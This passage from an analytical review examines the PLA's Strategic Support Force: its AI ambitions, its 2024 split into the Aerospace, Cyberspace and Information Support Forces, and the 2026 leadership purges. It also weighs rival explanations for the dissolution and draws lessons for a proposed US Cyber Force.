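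PLA doctrine moved further in this direction after 2018. Mayer's short commentary *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025) describes how the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* made intelligentized war the main model of future conflict. That edition came from the same university as the 2015 edition that Costello and McReynolds used. In Mayer's reading, the PLA wants AI to speed up decisions at the top more than to give junior commanders greater freedom. Like its predecessors, the textbook is evidence of ambition, but it does not establish what any unit has in service.

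Amy Nelson and Gerald Epstein connect AI directly to the SSF in *The PLA's Strategic Support Force and AI Innovation* (Brookings, 2022). They describe the force as having "something like a mandate to innovate" and cite evidence that it had more contracts for AI-related equipment than any other PLA service. The contracts, which covered areas such as intelligence, electronic warfare, training and target recognition, are the best evidence that the SSF itself was pursuing AI, but they do not show whether the equipment worked or reached operational units.

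Nelson and Epstein inferred much of what they wrote about the force's use of AI from its missions. The SSF handled large, fast-changing streams of data, which suit AI. They thought China was probably exploring ways to use AI to manage groups of satellites and find targets in satellite images. In cyber and electronic warfare, AI could guide an intruder through an enemy network or classify unfamiliar radar signals. They did not expect the SSF to lead the PLA's work on AI as a whole. They thought the Academy of Military Science or the National University of Defense Technology was more likely to develop software to help commanders make decisions.

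More recent procurement records cover the whole PLA. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 to identify its priorities in AI for command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. These areas include much of the SSF's old work. The requests record what the PLA wanted to buy. Because the SSF still existed for roughly the first two-thirds of the period, the collection as a whole cannot be treated as evidence about its successors.

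In April, CW Pakistan (2026), a Pakistani news outlet, reported that the PLA had deployed an AI agent to support decisions by battalion commanders. It based the report on a March paper by Bo Huang of the National University of Defense Technology and colleagues, who had built the agent into a command information platform. This is more than a plan or a purchase request, but a platform "capable of supporting" battalion operations is not necessarily in regular use. The university's involvement fits Nelson and Epstein's expectation about who would develop such software.

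The link between AI and the ISF is weaker. Wuthnow writes that it would be "logical to assume" that upgrading the ISF's systems was partly meant to give commanders AI tools. He cites a Chinese article about networks that could analyse data, predict trends and evaluate battle plans. He also cites a PLA senior colonel who claimed that commanders in past wars spent 85 percent of their time processing information and 15 percent on operational questions, and that networked systems would reverse the proportions. The colonel was describing network integration, which need not involve AI. Wuthnow's inference is reasonable, since PLA writers have long associated faster decision-making with intelligentized war, but he does not identify an AI programme in the ISF.

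Other recent studies show that command is now a central concern in Chinese thinking about AI. Yuan (2026) reports that Chinese analysts regard generative AI as a core technology for producing information for decisions and tracking a changing battlefield. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, say that integrating AI into operations and strategy is increasingly central to "intelligentization", which they call a top priority for Xi.

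In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI because they lack systematic and reliable information. She found applications already visible in areas such as unmanned systems, but judged that AI-enabled battlefield command was still distant. The battalion tool reported in 2026 suggests progress toward part of that goal, though it is much narrower than the "command brain" that PLA researchers hope to build. The researchers want better simulations to train officers who have never fought a war and to generate the data that such a system would need.

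## What the changes of 2017–2019 and 2024 show

The PLA changed the SSF twice after Costello and McReynolds began studying it. Between 2017 and 2019 it gave the force a third component, for communications and network defence, and in 2024 it abolished the force. Costello and McReynolds then wrote a new account of why the force had existed, and other analysts disagreed with them.

### A third branch

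From 2017 the reform reached the PLA's lower-level units, a stage that Chinese sources call "below the neck". During this stage the PLA transferred the Information Support Base, which ran and defended its main communications networks, from the CMC's Joint Staff Department to the SSF. According to Wuthnow, the base also oversaw communications brigades in the theaters.

The PLA renamed it the Information Communication Base, according to J. Michael Dahm, who studies the PLA. In *A Disturbance in the Force* (2024), Dahm judges that it was a corps-grade organisation directly under SSF headquarters, which put it below the space and cyber branches. Costello and McReynolds, writing in the same issue of China Brief, call it a "quasi 'third branch'". They add that the PLA created or designated new joint units and filled in the middle levels of command that the cyber branch had lacked.

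The monograph still placed the base under the Joint Staff Department, which may already have been out of date at publication. Wuthnow notes that the PLA had shown an "SSF information support team" at a parade in 2017, and the news report that Costello and McReynolds later cited for the new branch dates from June 2018.

Their method would have made the transfer easy to miss, because the base's designator (Unit 61001, according to Dahm) is outside the SSF's block.

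After the transfer, the SSF handled network defence as well as espionage and attack. Dahm estimates that it may have had between 200,000 and 250,000 people, or 10 to 12 percent of China's active troops.

### The dissolution and the successor forces

On 19 April 2024 Xi presented a flag to the new ISF at a ceremony in Beijing. The Ministry of National Defense announced that the PLA was withdrawing the SSF's designation. The space and cyber branches, now the Aerospace Force and the Cyberspace Force, came directly under the CMC along with the ISF. So did the Joint Logistic Support Force, which the PLA had created in 2016.

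There had been signs of a change. Dahm points out that the US Department of Defense used the names Aerospace Force and Cyberspace Force in its 2023 report on China's military, and that Chinese-language media were speculating about a break-up by January 2024. Wuthnow still calls the decision surprising, since the PLA had overturned no other Xi-era military reform.

| Force | Origin in the SSF | Probable work | Main uncertainty |
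|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace Force | Space Systems Department | Launches, satellite control, reconnaissance from space, tracking of objects in orbit, anti-satellite weapons | Which anti-satellite weapons it holds |
| Cyberspace Force | Network Systems Department | Cyber espionage and attack, strategic electronic warfare | Whether it kept the 311 Base for psychological warfare |
| Information Support Force | Information Communication Base | Military networks, communications, network defence, allocation of radio frequencies | Which satellites it manages |

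Most of this comes from analysts who assume that each force kept its units and work. In China Brief, Costello and McReynolds assign both ground-launched and space-based anti-satellite weapons to the Aerospace Force. They left this question open in 2018 and give no new evidence for the change. They also think the Aerospace Force inherited the navigation and mapping stations. Wuthnow cites them for the view that the ISF handles navigation and mapping, but their article does not support this view.

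All three forces appear to have the same grade, one step below the services and the theater commands. In *The PLA’s New Information Support Force*, a paper for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, Mulvaney infers from the order of names in the official announcement that the Aerospace Force is the most senior of the three. The reform gave the space and cyber branches a new superior but did not raise their grade. The communications base gained most because it rose to the same grade as those branches.

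Dahm thinks the ISF probably runs the integrated command platform, the computer system that PLA headquarters work on. Wuthnow finds three priorities for the force in Chinese sources: making the services' communications equipment compatible, speeding up commanders' decisions and protecting networks from attack. He compares the force's network management to that of the Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides communications for the US military.

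The PLA has continued to build up the force. *New Frontiers in China's Military Organisation* (2025), published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research institute, describes the force's first 18 months. Xi inspected its headquarters in December 2024 and told its officers to make better use of data, protect their networks and enforce discipline. In May 2025 the defence ministry announced a university for the force. The PLA formed the university from two existing communications schools, and its main campus is in Wuhan.

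### Leadership in late 2026

The ISF's first leaders came from SSF headquarters. Its commander, Lieutenant General Bi Yi, had been an SSF deputy commander. Its political commissar, the officer who represents the party in a unit, was General Li Wei, who had held the same post in the SSF.

On 29 October 2026 the party's Central Committee confirmed Li's expulsion from the party for serious violations of discipline and law. The communiqué, which 中国侨网, a state-run news site for Chinese abroad, reproduced as *受权发布丨中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), names him but doesn't say what he did or when.

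The Cyberspace Force has also lost a senior officer, Lieutenant General Zhang Minghua. In June 2026 the national legislature removed him and five other officers from its membership, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Today.Az's *China removes 6 PLA officers, ex-financial regulator from national legislature* (2026). *全国人大常委会：六名将领涉嫌严重违纪违法 被罢免全国人大代表* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, later reported the reason stated in an official gazette, which was that all six were suspected of serious violations.

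Another of the six, Xu Xueqiang, headed the CMC's Equipment Development Department and had been commander-in-chief of the human spaceflight programme since 2022. That he held both posts suggests that the programme's leadership was still outside the space branch, as the monograph had reported in 2018. However, in 2024 Costello and McReynolds listed crewed spaceflight among the Aerospace Force's missions.

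The officers appointed in 2024 may no longer lead the three forces. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to fill many senior PLA posts.

The CMC has few members left to supervise them. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that the removal of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli on 28 August left two active members, including Xi, on a commission that once had seven. The other was Zhang Shengmin, whom the party promoted to its Politburo in October. ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) described him as the commission's only remaining general.

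This makes one of Wuthnow's warnings more serious. He wrote in 2025 that Xi could give the CMC only part of his time, that it had no other members with high-tech expertise, and that replacing one force with three would give it more to oversee. He thought that without effective supervision the new forces could become fiefdoms whose leaders hid embarrassing information and took bribes.

### A holding company

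Chinese sources did not explain the SSF's dissolution. In China Brief, Costello and McReynolds argue that the SSF was probably a transitional structure, a "holding company" for units until they were ready to stand alone. In 2015 the space and cyber units had no common organisation, and the cyber units lacked middle levels of command, so the CMC would have had great difficulty turning them into independent forces at once.

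A plan to split the force later would explain several oddities. The PLA never resolved the clash of grades between the SSF's Staff Department and its branches, although the reorganisation of 2017–2019 was a good opportunity. As far as Costello and McReynolds could see, it never created bases where space and cyber officers would run operations together. It also kept the communications units separate from both. If the CMC planned a split, it had no reason to do the painful work of fixing these problems, so Costello and McReynolds suspect that they were "features" rather than "bugs". The three parts left the SSF in 2024 largely unchanged.

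But a failed merger could have produced the same evidence. Officers may have resisted changes that threatened their grades, or SSF headquarters may have been too weak to impose them. Costello and McReynolds cite no statement from the time of the SSF's creation that it was temporary. They are also more confident in their summary, where they write that the SSF was "likely" designed mainly as a transitional structure, than in the body of the article, where they write that this "may have been" the CMC's intent.

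Costello and McReynolds think scandals probably hastened the SSF's dissolution, and may even have prompted it. Ju Qiansheng, the SSF's last commander, and Li Shangfu, a defence minister who had earlier served in the SSF, reportedly came under investigation in 2023 over corrupt procurement. In February of that year, the United States shot down a Chinese spy balloon that had crossed its territory. Microsoft also revealed Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure, which the PLA was suspected of carrying out.

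### A surplus layer of management

Wuthnow disputes both parts of this account. He knows of no case in which the PLA set up a major headquarters purely as a transitional arrangement, and he thinks Xi's remarks at the founding expressed a hope that the force would last. He also asks why space and cyber forces needed an incubator when the logistics force did not.

On corruption, he says that Li's offences concerned his later job at the Equipment Development Department, and that Ju reappeared without facing charges. The Rocket Force had worse corruption, yet Xi did not disband it.

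Wuthnow thinks the SSF had become "a bureaucratic nuisance". Space and cyber forces use different technologies for different purposes, and most modern militaries keep them apart. The SSF did little to coordinate them, but it stood between them and the CMC, so China's leaders knew less about sensitive programmes. He accepts that the balloon may have mattered because SSF leaders might have failed to pass on vital information about it.

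The extra layer could also have slowed support to the theater commands, because the SSF held the same grade as they did, which made coordination harder. Wuthnow thinks the PLA can develop standard procedures for lending support units to theater commanders now that the support forces all rank below the theaters.

His argument from precedent is the weakest part of this reply, because the 2015 reform did many things the PLA had not done before. Xi's hopeful words are also weak evidence, since a leader founding a force would be unlikely to announce its end. The comparison with logistics is better, though Costello and McReynolds could answer that space and cyber units started from a less coherent organisation.

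The transfer of the communications base into the SSF in 2017–2019 is stronger evidence against the view that the SSF was a holding company. The base already had a headquarters, brigades and a place in the Joint Staff Department, so it needed an incubator less than the space and cyber units did. Moving it makes more sense if the PLA still expected the SSF to last. Costello and McReynolds reply only that the base may have needed the following five to seven years to mature.

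On the evidence so far, Wuthnow's explanation is somewhat more likely because it does not assume an unannounced plan. Costello and McReynolds's more modest claim, that the CMC designed the force knowing it might be temporary, is compatible with Wuthnow's account. Planners could have hoped the branches would cooperate but kept them separate enough to split if they did not.

Dahm suggests that corruption, bureaucratic infighting and the search for efficiency may all have contributed to the dissolution, but also that the SSF may simply have become "irrelevant" because its parts worked largely without its staff. For this last point he cites a report in a Canadian edition of the newspaper Ming Pao from three months before the dissolution. He warns against calling the SSF a failed experiment, since the PLA kept building up the capabilities the SSF had gathered. The Takshashila Institution uses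 that phrase for the attempt to run space, cyber and information forces under one command. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the capabilities could grow while the joint headquarters failed.

He also offers a reason for creating the ISF that is unrelated to the SSF's faults. The US military was trying to connect the sensors and weapons of all its services through its Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme, and the ISF may be China's response.

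Li Wei's expulsion does not settle the argument over the corruption theory. Although he had been a senior leader of the SSF, he was expelled two and a half years after its dissolution, and the alleged offences could date from either post or from earlier in his career.

### Lessons for a US Cyber Force

American officials and experts have been debating whether to create a Cyber Force, a separate service that would recruit, train and equip people for cyber operations. Lauryn Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, looks to the SSF for guidance in CSIS's *Force Design for the Twenty-First Century Fight* (2025). She draws three lessons:

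- Creating the SSF was a major change in itself, and the United States should likewise organise its forces around the links between space, cyber and information.
- A separate force does not automatically bring better integration. A Cyber Force would need clear ways of working with the other services, especially the young Space Force.
- The United States may not need to get the design right the first time, provided it checks whether the new structure solves the problems it was meant to solve.

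The second lesson has the best support, because analysts who disagree about why the SSF ended agree that its branches remained separate. The comparison with a US Cyber Force is still loose, because the SSF tried to combine several fields under one headquarters and a Cyber Force would cover only one. The closer Chinese counterpart is the Cyberspace Force, which had existed on its own for only about a year when Williams wrote.

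The third lesson is sensible advice, but the SSF is a doubtful example of it. CSIS refers to the force's "apparent trial period", but nobody outside the PLA knows whether Chinese leaders saw the force as a trial. It is also not yet clear whether the new arrangement works better.

### The 2018 claims in hindsight

The monograph described the force's organisation and weaknesses well, but it was less successful in explaining what the PLA would gain from the force.

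| Claim or suggestion in 2018 | Later evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The SSF had two main branches, for space and cyber operations | Both became separate forces in 2024 | Correct, though a third branch was forming |
| Communications and network defence lay outside it | The PLA moved them in during 2017–2019 | Soon outdated, perhaps before publication |
| The SSF answered directly to the CMC | Its successors do too | Consistent with later practice |
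| The structure might be transitional | The PLA dissolved it after eight years | Right that it might not last; intent unproven |
| Integration between its parts was weak | The branches remained largely separate | Correct |
| The PLA might create a separate "information support force" | It did so in 2024 | Correct |
| The main purpose was synergy | The authors say the expected synergies "failed to materialize" | Wrong about the result; still plausible as a motive |
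| Joining support and operations was "a wise decision" | The PLA split them, but only in part | Doubtful for the force as a whole |

Costello and McReynolds listed several outcomes as possibilities, so they deserve less credit than if they had predicted them. Their most impressive suggestion is an information support force, because it was specific and matched the eventual name.

Their central thesis, about synergy, held up less well. By 2024 they thought the SSF's main purpose had probably been to house and develop separate forces. They do not discuss this reversal in the new article, and they cite the monograph only once, on the psychological warfare base. The two positions are also hard to reconcile. If the CMC had always meant to keep the branches apart, it would not have expected much synergy between them, and the lack of it would not have been the "missed opportunity" they call it in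 China Brief.

Wuthnow's account is more favorable to the 2018 monograph than Costello and McReynolds's own revision is. If reformers wanted cooperation but failed to get it, the monograph was right about their motive and wrong only about whether the structure could produce cooperation.

The "wise decision" is harder to judge, because the PLA kept some of the SSF's combinations. The Aerospace Force still brings together the people who launch satellites and those who use them, and it probably has both support and attack missions. The Cyberspace Force still combines the old espionage and network attack units. The surviving combinations mostly join units that work in the same field. The PLA gave up the link between space and cyber forces when it removed their common headquarters, and it separated network defence from attack again.
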